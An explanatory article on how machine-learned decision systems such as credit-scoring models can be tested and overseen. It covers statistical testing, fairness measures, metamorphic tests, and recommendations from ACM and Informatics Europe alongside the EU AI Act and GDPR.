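# Testing and human oversight of machine-learned decision systems: technical recommendations and EU law

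## What is a machine-learned decision system, and why is it hard to check?

An automated decision system is software whose output determines or strongly influences a decision about a person or a physical action. Banks use such systems to decide on loans, employers to screen applicants, and public authorities to allocate benefits and look for tax fraud. Similar techniques steer self-driving cars. Programmers wrote the rules for older systems, whereas in a machine-learned system a computer derives the rule from records of past cases. The result may be a formula with millions of numbers.

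Computer scientists and lawmakers have both responded to this change. *When Computers Decide* (Larus, Hankin and colleagues, 2018) sets out recommendations on behalf of two European computing associations. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) began to apply the same year, and its AI Act entered into force in August 2024. All three rely on people being able to find out how a system behaves and correct it when it goes wrong. How far people can do this depends a good deal on where the system's decision rule came from.

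### From examples to an outcome

A hypothetical lender has records of 200,000 past loans. Each record holds what the lender knew when the customer applied (income, debts, payment history) and a label recording whether the customer later defaulted. A training program takes a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and changes them until the formula's outputs fit the labels as closely as possible. Larus and colleagues illustrate the idea with used cars. They plot price against mileage, find the straight line that lies closest to the known sales, and use it to estimate the price of a car that was not among them.

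Logistic regression is a common formula for predicting a yes-or-no event such as default. It multiplies each input by its own parameter, adds the results, and converts the total z into a number between 0 and 1 by computing p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). The lender reads p as the applicant's estimated chance of default. A neural network can make the same kind of estimate, but it uses far more parameters and can combine the inputs in ways that a simple sum cannot.

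The score p is only an estimate, so the lender needs a threshold to turn it into a decision. Suppose the lender earns €1,000 on a loan that the customer repays and loses €4,000 on one that goes bad. Lending is then profitable on average when (1 − p) × 1,000 is more than p × 4,000, which holds when p is below 0.2. So the lender refuses everyone with a score above 20%. The learned decision rule is the model and the threshold together. The threshold comes from what the lender gains or loses on a loan, not from the training data, and changing it would change who gets a loan even if the model stayed the same.

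The rule can go wrong in two ways. A false positive is an applicant whom the lender refuses but who would have repaid. ("Positive" here means that the system predicted a default, which is not good news for the applicant.) A false negative is an applicant whom the lender accepts and who then defaults. Here is how 1,000 applicants might fall out if 100 of them would default:

| | Would repay | Would default |
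|---|---|---|
| Refused | 90 (false positives) | 60 |
| Accepted | 810 | 40 (false negatives) |

The rule gets 870 cases right, or 87%. Accepting everybody would get 90% right but earn the lender €500,000, compared with €650,000 under the rule. A checker therefore learns little from accuracy alone. The lender's profit is also an incomplete measure, because it doesn't count the effect on the 90 people whom the lender wrongly refused. A lower threshold would lead to fewer bad loans but more wrongful refusals.

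### Deciding, recommending and sorting

The lender can give the same score more or less influence over the decision. Its software can use the score to refuse applicants with no person involved. It can show a loan officer the score and a suggested answer, and leave the decision to the officer. Or it can use the score only to sort applications, sending those with high scores to a specialist and the rest through a quick routine check.

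In practice, a recommendation can in effect become a decision because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Sorting can also affect people, as *When Is a Decision Automated?* (Palmiotto, 2024) shows with examples from immigration offices. Some sorting is close to clerical. For the millions of people who applied to stay in the United Kingdom after Brexit, a system matched each application to a caseworker with suitable skills. But between 2015 and 2020 the UK Home Office also ran a "visa streaming" tool that put applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality, and officers looked harder at those rated riskier. The Home Office defended the tool as "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them". Another of its tools, in use since 2019, sorts couples who plan to marry into green and red. A red result can lead to interviews, a visit to the couple's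 home, or a delay of up to seventy days before any official has decided anything about the marriage.

Palmiotto reports that visa applications from certain nationalities failed more often and took longer. That pattern doesn't prove that the sorting caused the refusals, since the groups may have differed in other ways. Still, extra scrutiny burdens even people who get their visa, and it gives officers more chances to find a reason to refuse. The Home Office dropped the tool in August 2020, before a court could hear the challenge to it, and the details of the algorithm remain unknown.

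### Why ordinary software testing does not carry over

A programmer who writes a function to compute monthly repayments can test it easily. For an interest-free loan of €12,000 over twelve months, the function should return €1,000 a month, and any other answer means it has a bug. The test works because somebody knows the right answer in advance. Testers call a source of right answers a test oracle.

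Nobody knows the correct default probability for an applicant who earns €31,000, owes €9,000 and has missed two payments. If the lender could write down the correct score for every applicant, it would not need to train a model. It therefore has no test oracle, meaning an independent statement of what the score should be. *Software Testing for Machine Learning* (2022) attributes the missing oracle to the stochastic, changeable behaviour of learned systems, and notes that the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker described "non-testable" programs as early as 1982. The emphasis on randomness seems misplaced in the lender's case, because a credit model with fixed parameters returns the same score for the same application every time.

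Even once the outcome is known, a single case cannot show whether a score was right. If an applicant with a score of 10% defaults, the score may still have been good, because one in ten such applicants should default. An error shows only across a group, for example if 30% of the applicants who scored 10% go on to default. The specification therefore has to be statistical. Alenezi (2026), in *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems*, defines it as a chosen set of test cases, a list of measures such as accuracy or a gap between groups, and a limit for each measure. A version of the system is acceptable if it stays within every limit. Because testers see only a sample of cases, they can at best cap the probability, δ, that a version that should fail will pass. A pass therefore guarantees less than it does for the repayment function, and it applies only to the kind of cases in the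 test set.

Conventional testing also works from small to large. Programmers test individual components, then test the system built from them. Larus and colleagues object that a learned model has no such components, so testers can only test it as a whole. This slightly overstates the problem for the simplest models, where anyone can look up the parameter for missed payments. But the right value for that parameter depends on the model's other inputs. If the lender drops debts from the inputs and retrains the model, the parameter for missed payments will shift, because people with large debts tend to miss more payments and the parameter now has to reflect both. Alenezi calls this kind of dependence entanglement. Even if the lender's code is correct, bad records can produce a bad rule. *Machine Learning Testing* (2019), a survey of the field, includes the data and the underlying software framework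 among the places where a bug can occur.

There are also too many possible cases to test them all. If each of 20 inputs can take ten values, there are 10²⁰ (100 billion billion) different possible applications. A computer that scored a million applications a second would need about 3.2 million years to score them all. The lender's 200,000 past loans cover at most one combination in 500 trillion. Adding another input with ten values would multiply the number of possible applications by ten.

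Ordinary programs also have huge input spaces, but testers can cope because they can see in the code where the behaviour changes. If a program refuses everyone who earns less than €20,000, testing one case on each side of that threshold covers many others. Logistic regression allows some of this reasoning, since raising one input always moves the score in the same direction. In a large neural network, raising an input may move the score either way, and two nearly identical inputs can get very different results. Larus and colleagues describe an image classifier that mistook a stop sign with a few marks on it for a 45-mph speed limit sign.

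Some jumps can harm the applicant without making the system harder to test. Scores of 19.9% and 20.1% lead to opposite outcomes, as they would with any cut-off, including one that a person wrote. It is more worrying if a model's score jumps from 8% to 35% when income changes by €50, because a tester who has checked one applicant then knows nothing certain about a nearly identical one.

### Where the errors come from

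Many errors start with the training examples. The lender sees repayment only from people to whom it lent money. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024) explains how this affects credit scoring. If past acceptance depended only on the recorded attributes, the labels are "missing at random", meaning that P(a | X, y) = P(a | X), where a is acceptance, X the recorded attributes and y the repayment outcome. Accepted applicants can then stand in for refused ones with the same attributes, provided that some applicants with those attributes were accepted. But suppose loan officers turned down people with good scores because of court judgments for unpaid debt that were never entered in the data. The accepted applicants are then safer than refused ones with the same recorded attributes, and a model trained on them will overestimate how likely the group as a whole is to repay.

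The same gap spoils the evaluation, because a real lender could not fill in the table above. It would know the 810, the 40 and that it had refused 150 people, but not how many of those 150 would have repaid. Statistical corrections exist, but they can add noise because nobody knows the true reasons the labels are missing.

Labels cause problems even when they are complete. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), who examine systems that make decisions about individuals by predicting their future, describe a mismatch between what an organisation can measure and what it cares about. The lender wants to know who can afford a loan, but its records show who missed, say, three payments in a row. A customer is recorded as a defaulter even if the payments were missed because their bank mishandled the transfers, and as a success even if they kept up by skipping the rent. Where the label is a past human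 judgement, such as whom a company hired, the model is trained to reproduce any prejudice in those judgements.

Conditions also change after training. Wang and colleagues observe that training data rarely match the setting in which an organisation uses the model. When interest rates rise or a large local employer closes, a model that fitted last year's borrowers fits this year's less well. Alenezi stresses that this decline gives no visible sign, because the code, data and parameters have not changed since the system passed its tests. A lender may find out late, because loans take months or years to go bad. Retraining on newer data helps, but it produces a new rule to which the old test results do not apply.

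### What the rules can compel, and whom

None of this obliges a lender to go looking for errors. Whether it must depends on the kind of document that tells it to.

A professional association's recommendations are not legally binding. Neither are the EU's own recommendations, which have "no binding force" under Article 288 of the EU's founding treaty. Guidance from an authority explains how that authority interprets the law. The Bundesnetzagentur, a German regulator, notes that the European Commission's guidelines on what counts as an AI system are not legally binding either. Companies would still be unwise to ignore guidance. Palmiotto finds that national data protection authorities and courts followed the official guidelines on automated decisions under the GDPR before the EU's Court of Justice had ruled on the point.

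A technical standard is an agreed method or specification from a standards organisation. Following one is generally voluntary, but the AI Act gives some standards indirect force. A provider that follows a "harmonised" standard, meaning one with its reference published in the EU's Official Journal, is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. A provider that does not follow the standard has to show by other means that it complies.

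Directives and regulations are both binding law. A directive requires member states to achieve a result but lets each choose how, so a company normally complies with it by following a national statute. A regulation applies directly, in the same words, in every member state. The GDPR is a regulation that replaced a 1995 directive on data protection. The AI Act is also a regulation, though a regulation's duties can start to apply after the regulation itself takes effect. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (EUR-Lex, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed the main duties for uses such as credit assessment from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. One reason given in its preamble is that the technical standards, which are voluntary, were late.

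The duties depend on an organisation's role. The AI Act, as worded on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines the provider as whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its own work. The GDPR has a separate role, the controller, who decides why and how to process personal data.

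One company can be provider, deployer and controller at once. "Putting into service" includes supply for a company's own use, so a lender that builds a credit model and runs it under its own name is both provider and deployer. It is also the controller of its applicants' data. If the lender instead buys the model from a software firm that sells it under the firm's own brand, the firm is the provider. The lender is still the deployer and the controller for its decisions about applicants, even though it may never have seen the data used to build the model.

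## What have computing associations recommended?

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) is the world's largest scientific society for computing. Informatics Europe represents university departments and research laboratories across Europe. Between them they have published advice on automated decisions since 2017. Some of this advice is not official ACM policy, because ACM's Council or Executive Committee must adopt a statement to make it official. ACM generally attributes papers from its European policy committee to that committee alone.

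### The seven principles of 2017

ACM's US policy council approved a Statement on Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability in January 2017. ACM's European committee endorsed it, and the two bodies reissued it together in May. *Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability* (2017), a post by ACM's interest group on artificial intelligence (SIGAI), reproduces the statement's seven principles in full.

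| Principle | What the two bodies asked for |
|---|---|
| Awareness | Owners, designers, builders and users should know how bias can enter a system and what harm it can do. |
| Access and redress | Regulators should encourage ways for affected people to question decisions and obtain redress. |
| Accountability | Institutions should answer for the decisions of the algorithms they use, even if they cannot explain them in detail. |
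| Explanation | Institutions should, ideally, explain both the procedure and the individual decision. |
| Data provenance | Builders should keep a description of how they collected the training data, and look for biases in it. |
| Auditability | Institutions should record models, algorithms, data and decisions, so that an auditor can examine them if anyone suspects harm. |
| Validation and testing | Institutions should validate their models rigorously, document the results and routinely test for discriminatory harm. |

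The two bodies said institutions "should" test for discrimination, but only "encouraged" them to explain decisions and publish test results. Under the principles, institutions are responsible for their decisions even when they can't explain them. The principles would allow a lender to use a neural network that nobody can explain, but the lender would still be responsible for every refusal.

Auditability has the clearest practical requirements. Suppose the hypothetical lender refuses an applicant in March, and she complains in October, after the lender has retrained its model twice. To find out what happened, an auditor needs the model and threshold used in March and her application as it stood then, because the October model did not decide her case.

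Under the seven principles, people become involved after a decision takes effect, when somebody complains or investigates. None of the principles recommends that a person review decisions beforehand.

### The white paper of 2018

Larus and colleagues covered much more ground in *When Computers Decide*. ACM (2018) released the white paper in March of that year and announced a panel in Brussels a week later, with two European Commission officials among the speakers. It makes ten recommendations:

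1. Establish measures and standards to ensure that automated decision systems are fair.
2. Keep ethics central to their development and use, with the help of ethics committees and perhaps a new European agency.
3. Teach and promote design that starts from social values.
4. Define who is legally responsible for the systems and their effects.
5. Consider the economic consequences fully.
6. Make organisations that use the systems disclose how they collect and use data.
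7. Spend more public money on non-commercial research.
8. Teach all university students about machine learning.
9. Add ethics and critical thinking to technical courses.
10. Improve the public's understanding.

Half of these recommendations concern teaching or research. Only the first deals directly with whether a system treats people properly, and it calls for standards without proposing any.

Larus and colleagues are more demanding in the body of the paper, where they set three conditions for complex systems that make decisions without human involvement. One is accountability, which means that creators, manufacturers, operators, maintainers and users each answer for their part of the process. Another is responsibility, which means that all of them are socially and legally responsible for the decisions. Oddly, they include the automated decision maker itself among those responsible, although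 they leave open whether such a system could have legal personality.

The remaining condition, traceability, is the hardest for software to meet. The system must be able to show, without help, why it made its decision, using "empirical, experimental or other evidence" that rules out several alternatives. The lender could not meet this condition by printing a score of 24% next to a threshold of 20%. It would need evidence that refusing this applicant was better than, for example, offering a smaller loan, and a model that only predicts default on the loan requested cannot provide that evidence. The paper also calls inexplicability "fundamental" to many models, deep neural networks in particular. Taken literally, the condition would therefore bar those networks from deciding alone. The paper doesn't draw that conclusion, and its fourth recommendation offers the three conditions only as a basis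 for debate about new law.

Larus and colleagues are firmer about liability, and want lawmakers to revisit the blanket disclaimers that come with almost all software. Such disclaimers may be acceptable for a video game but not for a self-driving car. The proposed European agency would help by hosting the debate and recommending legislation. It "could oversee" the development and use of machine-learned systems throughout Europe, and in time issue guidelines and regulations. Larus and colleagues do not say whether the agency could inspect systems, order companies to withdraw them or impose fines.

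They also wrote that "testing alone will not suffice" to settle whether a system will behave ethically, for reasons beyond the practical obstacles of too many inputs and no separate components. Hard ethical situations are uncommon, so they seldom appear in training data, and a small change in a scene can turn an appropriate response into a lethal one. They offer the stop sign with a few marks on it as proof, but that example supports only the narrower claim that a model that passes tests on clean signs may still fail on marked ones. Somebody found that failure by testing the model on a marked sign.

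In addition to testing, Larus and colleagues mostly recommend work at the design stage. They favour value-sensitive design, in which developers study how a technology affects both its users and other people, and build it with those people's values in mind. For self-driving cars, they also want manufacturers to prove rigorously that the technology is safe under stated conditions of use. But they acknowledge that no agreed metric or evaluation procedure existed at the time, and that a manufacturer can hardly show a fall in road deaths before its cars are in widespread use. They suggest a standard catalogue of test scenarios, though nobody had written one and it was unclear who should maintain it.

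### Personal data, and people who cannot take over

The white paper is inconsistent about personal data. Its foreword cites Article 22 of the GDPR, which gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions made solely by automated means. It concludes that the paper should consider only uses that do not rely on personal information, such as game-playing. Yet the paper illustrates a counterfactual explanation with a person whom a lender turned down on an income of £30,000 and would have accepted on £45,000. It also discusses software that advises judges on sentences. The exclusion was a mistake, since Article 22 has exceptions and organisations do make automated decisions about people, and the paper is more useful for not keeping to it.

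According to the white paper, it is "not clear" whether the GDPR requires explanations at all. However, an article about the paper in Communications of the ACM, the association's magazine, said that the regulation "requires explanation of automated decisions involving people".

Another tension is over how useful it is to have a person on hand. Flight control systems are so reliable that pilots often have little to do except monitor them. Larus and colleagues warn that when something unexpected happens, pilots often can't intervene effectively because they don't know enough about the situation to decide quickly. Fatal accidents have resulted. After its experience with distracted occupants, Google proposed self-driving cars that give occupants no controls. But Larus and colleagues also describe cars on the market at level 3 on a scale from 0 to 5, which drive themselves part of the time and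 rely on a driver who can take over at any moment. None of the ten recommendations addresses how to keep that driver able to do so.

The comparison with pilots is imperfect because a loan officer has minutes or days to decide, not seconds. But an officer who sees only a score and a suggested answer also lacks context, and having more time does not provide it.

### In the loop, on the loop, in command

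In April 2019, the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which advised the European Commission, named three forms of human involvement. The group was not a computing association, but its vocabulary has become common in the field. The Commission's summary page, *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), lists seven requirements: human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental well-being; and accountability. Organisations can achieve oversight through "human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop, and human-in-command approaches".

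With a human in the loop, a person can intervene in every decision cycle of the system. The law firm Kramer Levin's *European Commission Issues Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* says that in many cases this is not possible and not necessarily desirable. With a human on the loop, people intervene while designing the system and then monitor it in operation. A human in command oversees the system's overall activity and decides whether, when and how to use it.

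At the lender, an officer in the loop could stop any application before the decision went out. Staff on the loop would help design the system, then check the refusal rate each week and step in if it jumped. Managers in command would decide whether to use the model for mortgages as well as car loans, and how much discretion to leave to officers. An applicant whom the model wrongly refuses has a good chance of getting the decision corrected only if an officer is in the loop and notices the mistake.

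Specialists describe these terms differently. Another law firm, Pinsent Masons, describes "in the loop" as human intervention at every stage of a system's life cycle. A company could meet that description by consulting people throughout development and still let the software reject every applicant without human review.

The expert group also wrote a checklist to put the guidelines into practice. Organisations tried it out between June and December 2019, and the group published the final version in July 2020. The checklist is a self-assessment, so organisations judge their own answers.

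### The demands of 2022

In October 2022 ACM's US and European committees jointly issued a longer statement, *Statement on Principles for Responsible Algorithmic Systems*, with Baeza-Yates and Matthews (2022) as lead authors. Its nine principles cover the system's legitimacy and its designers' competence; the harm it may do; its security and privacy protection; how open its developers are about it; whether people can understand and explain it; how its operators maintain it; whether people can challenge and audit its decisions; who is responsible for those decisions; and the system's environmental impact.

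These keep much of the 2017 statement, but the new text begins with whether anyone should build the system. Designers need expertise in the field of use and a scientific basis for what the system is meant to do. Systems without that basis, such as software that infers personality from a photograph of a face, should not be used. Developers should also assess a system's likely impact before deploying it.

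The most specific recommendation is that a system should state its level of confidence in each output, and that a person should intervene when confidence is low. This is more precise than a general call for oversight because it identifies which cases need a person, but Baeza-Yates and Matthews do not say which of two kinds of uncertainty should bring one in. Suppose a lender's system gives two applicants a 21% risk of default, just above the lender's threshold of 20%. The lender has records of 5,000 past borrowers much like the first applicant, but only 20 like the second. If each score were the default rate among those similar borrowers, the first would have a standard error (roughly, its typical distance from the true rate) of 0.6 percentage points, and the second about 9. One kind of uncertainty is therefore about the score itself, and the lender has good reason to trust the first score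 and little reason to trust the second. The other kind is about whether each applicant will repay, and it is the same for both, since even a perfectly accurate 21% means that about four in five such applicants would repay.

They also say that systems with "critical impact on life and well-being" should require independent verification and validation. Developers should make third-party testing easier, for example by giving testers access through a programming interface and removing contract terms that discourage them from publishing their findings. Through such an interface, a researcher could send the lender's model thousands of invented applications and compare its outputs without seeing its parameters.

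The 2017 statement accepted that trade secrets, privacy or the risk of people gaming the system could justify giving access only to qualified people. The later statement keeps this exception but adds that companies should not use it to limit third-party scrutiny or to avoid admitting and repairing errors.

The recommendations call for organisations to record the system's requirements, changes, test cases and results, and to log errors found and fixed. They also call for organisations to keep the data, models and decisions that an auditor would need to reproduce a result, and for policy makers to make audit trails mandatory. An organisation that detects a problem should, under the recommendations, write down how it will fix it and in what circumstances it would suspend the system.

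The transparency a system needs would depend on its impact tier. Baeza-Yates and Matthews place threats to human life in the higher tiers, along with regulated areas such as hiring, housing, credit and the allocation of public resources. The lender's model would therefore have to meet stricter transparency requirements. It is unclear whether the model would also need independent verification, because that depends on a separate test and a refused loan may not count as "critical".

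The 2022 text still only encourages organisations to explain their decisions, but it adds a warning against after-the-fact rationalisations that do not reflect how the system reached its conclusion. According to the text, a wrong explanation may be worse than none in some settings, such as health care.

ACM (2022) stressed that no single approach would suit every system.

### Advice on the AI Act

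In December 2024 the European Commission was preparing guidelines on what counts as an AI system under EU law, and had not settled whether to exclude simple statistical methods. The ACM Europe Technology Policy Committee's *Comments in Response to European Commission Call for Evidence Survey* (2024) opposed excluding them, using credit scoring as an example. A lender may rely on one logistic regression, a combination of several, or combinations of combinations, and the committee saw no clear point at which these stop being "statistical methods". It wanted systems classified by the risk of their use, whatever the technique.

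That seems right for the applicant, who loses the same loan whichever formula the lender uses. The committee conceded that technique can affect how easy a system is to explain and reproduce. That could justify different checks for simpler models, but not exempting them from checks altogether.

The ACM Europe Technology Policy Committee had some success in influencing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models (models that can serve many purposes, such as those behind chatbots). In January 2025 it counted eight of its recommendations in the second draft and repeated four that the drafters had left out. In July, ACM's *Impact of ETPC Recommendations on the EU’s General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) announced that several of the committee's recommendations were in the code.

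By October 2025 the committee was asking for changes to the Act itself. *Systemic Risks Associated with Agentic AI* (Bellogín, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) is a brief on AI agents, which make plans and carry out tasks with little or no human oversight. It argues that the Act only partly addresses the risks, and that lawmakers should move from "static, product-focused regulation" to oversight that continues while a system is running. The brief's recommendations include amendments and additions to the Act, according to ACM's *Influential Policy Group Proposes Fundamental Rethinking of AI Regulation in Europe* (2025). A credit model with fixed parameters is very different from an agent, but it can also deteriorate after it has passed its tests, so the case for continuing checks applies to both.

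The Commission proposed its own amendments a few weeks later, in a package that included what became the Digital Omnibus on AI. Informatics Europe's *Recommendations for the EC Digital Omnibus Package on AI and Data* (2026) welcomed the aim of simplification but objected in particular to the Commission's plan to replace a duty on AI literacy with a general encouragement to member states. Informatics Europe argued that nobody can verify effective human oversight without a basic understanding of informatics. It asked for an official competence standard, with professional certification, as proof that an organisation meets its oversight duties.

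Informatics Europe also wanted academics to review, or even veto, technical standards that affect fundamental rights. Its members teach informatics and would presumably supply many of the reviewers, so it has an interest in the outcome. The point about literacy is still plausible, because an officer who does not know what a 21% score means can hardly tell when to overrule it. Even an officer who does know may misjudge when to overrule it.

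### What the recommendations leave open

All three ACM texts call for fairness or for tests of discriminatory harm, but none specifies a measure. The choice of measure can determine the result of a test. Suppose that 600 of the lender's 1,000 applicants belong to group A and 400 to group B, and that the lender somehow knows which of the people it refused would have repaid. As in the earlier example, the lender refused 150 applicants, 90 of them mistakenly.

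| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants refused | 80 of 600 (13%) | 70 of 400 (18%) |
| Share of those who would repay refused | 56 of 560 (10%) | 34 of 340 (10%) |
| Share of refusals that were mistaken | 56 of 80 (70%) | 34 of 70 (49%) |

The rule disadvantages group B if we compare refusal rates, treats the groups alike if we compare how many creditworthy people it turns away, and disadvantages group A if we compare how often a refusal is a mistake. Baeza-Yates and Matthews come closest to addressing this disagreement between measures. They recommend considering many measures and weighting them by field, since a missed illness may matter more than a false alarm in medicine, while a wrongful conviction may matter more than a missed one in criminal justice. They do not say who should choose the weights or what to do when the measures conflict.

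The recommendations don't set numerical limits either, for the acceptable gap between groups or for the confidence level below which a person steps in. The confidence threshold affects staffing costs. If the lender receives 50,000 applications a year and refers the least certain 10% to an officer for 20 minutes each, the reviews take about 1,670 hours, or roughly one full-time job. Referring 30% would take three. A lender that both pays for the reviews and sets the threshold has a reason to set it low, so that few cases are referred.

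The texts also don't say who should pay for independent verification. Baeza-Yates and Matthews doubt that market forces will lead companies to protect other people's interests, and they want public policy to require, or at least encourage, impact assessments and audits. But a verifier paid by the company has a reason to please it, and state-funded verification needs a public budget. Larus and colleagues asked for more public money for research, not for checks on particular systems.

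Enforcement is the largest gap, and it is partly deliberate. Baeza-Yates and Matthews leave liability to law and public policy and describe their principles as "inspirational". Larus and colleagues thought it inappropriate to be too specific when legal systems differ. This is reasonable for scientific societies, which have no power to inspect or punish anyone. But it means a lender could choose the fairness measure on which it does best, refer almost nobody to an officer, and still plausibly claim to follow every principle.

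## How can a learned decision rule be tested from the outside?

A tester can learn much about a decision rule by sending it inputs and reading its outputs. The methods are largely the same for a logistic regression, a neural network or a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots), because none of them requires looking at the parameters. But the tester directly observes only the cases she tries. Her conclusions about other cases rest on statistics, or on an assumption that they resemble the ones she tried.

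### Held-out tests and sampling error

In a held-out test, the lender sets aside some of its past loans, say 2,000, before training. It trains the model on the rest and counts the model's errors on those 2,000. Testing on the training records would make the model look more accurate than it is, because a model with enough parameters can fit those records almost perfectly and still do badly on new applicants.

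The error rate from such a test is an estimate. If the cases are independent and the error rate is e, the standard error for n cases is √(e(1 − e)/n), and the 95% margin is about twice that. An error rate of 10% therefore has a margin of about 4 percentage points when measured on 200 cases and about 1.3 points on 2,000. If a lender tests two models on 200 loans and finds error rates of 10% and 11%, it has almost no evidence about which is better.

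If a tester sees no failures, the formula is unsuitable because it gives a margin of zero. She can instead find the failure rate r at which n cases would have only a 5% chance of producing no failures. Solving (1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05 for n = 3,000 gives about 0.1%, so she can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below that. A shortcut is 3/n, known as the rule of three. Medical researchers use it for side effects that never appeared in a trial, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that "zero events detected" does not show that a treatment is harmless. The rule also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out. If only 150 of the 3,000 test cases are self-employed people, the limit for them is 2%, compared with 0.1% for the whole sample.

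Three thousand slight variations on 30 applications give little more evidence than 30 cases, because they aren't independent. If 30 independent cases produce no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is still about 10%. A tester can't count individual failures for credit scores, so she checks calibration instead. Among 500 borrowers with a predicted default risk near 10%, she should expect about 50 defaults, and if the scores are accurate the number will usually fall between 37 and 63. If 75 of them default, the scores are too low.

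A large test can still mislead. If the lender trains 50 versions of a model and keeps the one that does best on the 2,000 loans, part of that version's result is luck, and the lender needs a second set of untouched loans to find out how much. Testing on the most recent loans is also more realistic than testing on a random mix of old and new ones, because the model will be used only on future applicants. The held-out loans also exclude everyone the lender refused.

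Language models add another problem because their training data may include the test. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by generating new résumés from current job advertisements for each run of the test.

### Subgroups, and why fairness tests conflict

An average error rate can hide a much higher rate for one group. Suppose 200 of the lender's 2,000 test cases are people under 25. The overall error rate of 10% could combine a rate of 9% for older applicants with a rate of 19% for younger ones. With 200 young people, the margin of error on the 19% is about 5 points, so the gap is probably real. With only 40, the margin would be about 12 points, and the lender couldn't tell whether the gap was real.

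Checking many subgroups creates false alarms. If a lender makes 20 independent comparisons at the usual 95% confidence level, it has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" gap even when no real gaps exist. Statisticians correct for this by requiring stronger evidence for each comparison, but this makes them more likely to miss small, real gaps.

The harder question is what to compare, since the three measures applied to the lender's two groups in the previous section disagreed. Better engineering can't always remove this disagreement. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives precise definitions of the competing tests:

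- Statistical parity: the rule flags the same share of each group as high-risk.
- Error rate balance: the groups have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate.
- Predictive parity: the same share of flagged people in each group turn out to be real positives (here, defaulters).
- Calibration: a given score means the same risk in each group.

An identity ties several of these quantities together:

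FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

FPR is the false positive rate, the share of people who would repay but whom the lender refuses. The group's default rate is p. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of refused people who would in fact default. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of defaulters whom the lender fails to refuse. The identity is only a matter of counting. Here are two groups of 1,000 applicants, both with a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2:

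| | 20% default rate | 40% default rate |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 200 | 400 |
| Would default, and refused | 160 | 320 |
| All refusals | 200 | 400 |
| Mistaken refusals | 40 | 80 |
| Would repay | 800 | 600 |
| False positive rate | 40 of 800 (5%) | 80 of 600 (13%) |

A good payer in the second group is more than twice as likely to be refused as one in the first, although a refusal is equally reliable in both groups. The lender could lower the second group's false positive rate to 5% and keep the PPV at 0.8, but by the identity, the FNR would then rise to 0.7. The rule would miss 70% of defaulters in the second group, compared with 20% in the first. When default rates differ, predictive parity and error rate balance can both hold only in extreme cases, such as a rule that never refuses anyone by mistake.

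Chouldechova's example was COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White defendants to be rated high-risk. The company behind COMPAS replied that the tool satisfied predictive parity. Both claims fit the data. Because 51% of Black defendants reoffended, compared with 39% of White defendants, the error rates had to differ at any threshold with predictive parity.

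This doesn't excuse every gap. The identity links the measures but doesn't determine the size of the errors, and a more accurate model can reduce mistaken refusals in both groups. The default rate p also comes from the lender's own records. If those records wrongly label more people in one group as defaulters, the lender can pass a predictive parity test based on incorrect labels. Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one. That seems right, because someone has to decide which mistake matters most before a tester can say whether the rule passed.

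### Metamorphic tests

In a metamorphic test, the tester changes an input in a known way and checks whether the output changes, or stays the same, as it should. The tester doesn't need to know the correct answer for any single case. T.Y. Chen, S.C. Cheung and S.M. Yiu proposed the idea in 1998, according to *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026).

For the lender, one such relation is that raising income alone should never turn an approval into a refusal. Take an applicant who earns €31,000, owes €9,000 and has missed two payments. Suppose the model gives a score of 18%, below the threshold of 20%, so the lender approves the loan. The tester then submits the same application with three higher incomes:

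| Income | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| €31,000 | 18% | Approve |
| €32,000 | 17% | Approve |
| €35,000 | 21% | Refuse |
| €40,000 | 15% | Approve |

The rule fails the check at €35,000 because it refuses an applicant it approved at €31,000. The lender can't defend both decisions, whatever this applicant's true chance of default. A program can repeat the check on 5,000 past applications with ten pay rises each, which makes 50,000 comparisons, none of which needs a label.

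If the model also uses debt as a share of income, the tester has to recalculate that figure, or she will be testing an applicant who cannot exist. The relation must also be true of the product. It would be false for a subsidised loan open only to people below an income limit.

Metamorphic tests find contradictions between decisions, but a consistent rule can still be wrong about who will repay. For example, a rule that refused everyone would always pass this test.

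The number of violations a tester finds depends heavily on how she picks her cases. Sharma and Wehrheim (2020), in *Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models*, trained 90 models, using nine training methods on ten data sets. They looked for cases where raising an input such as income or education lowered the prediction when it should not have. A standard random testing tool found violations in 42 models, a version that spread its tests more evenly found them in 58, and their own method found them in 68. Their method trains a simple imitation of the model on the model's answers, uses a logic solver to compute violations in the imitation, and checks whether they also occur in the real model. When they don't, it retrains the imitation and starts again.

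One of the nine training methods was supposed to guarantee that this kind of violation could not happen. Only the imitation method found violations despite that guarantee, in two models out of ten. But the other two test methods found violations in nine models where the imitation method found none. If a single search finds no violations, that is therefore only weak evidence that there are none. Ruling them out for every possible input requires a proof based on the model's internals.

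Logistic regression also did badly, with violations in eight of its ten models. Raising one input always moves a logistic regression's score in the same direction, but training can produce the wrong direction, for instance when income is correlated with other inputs. A quick metamorphic test would detect this error.

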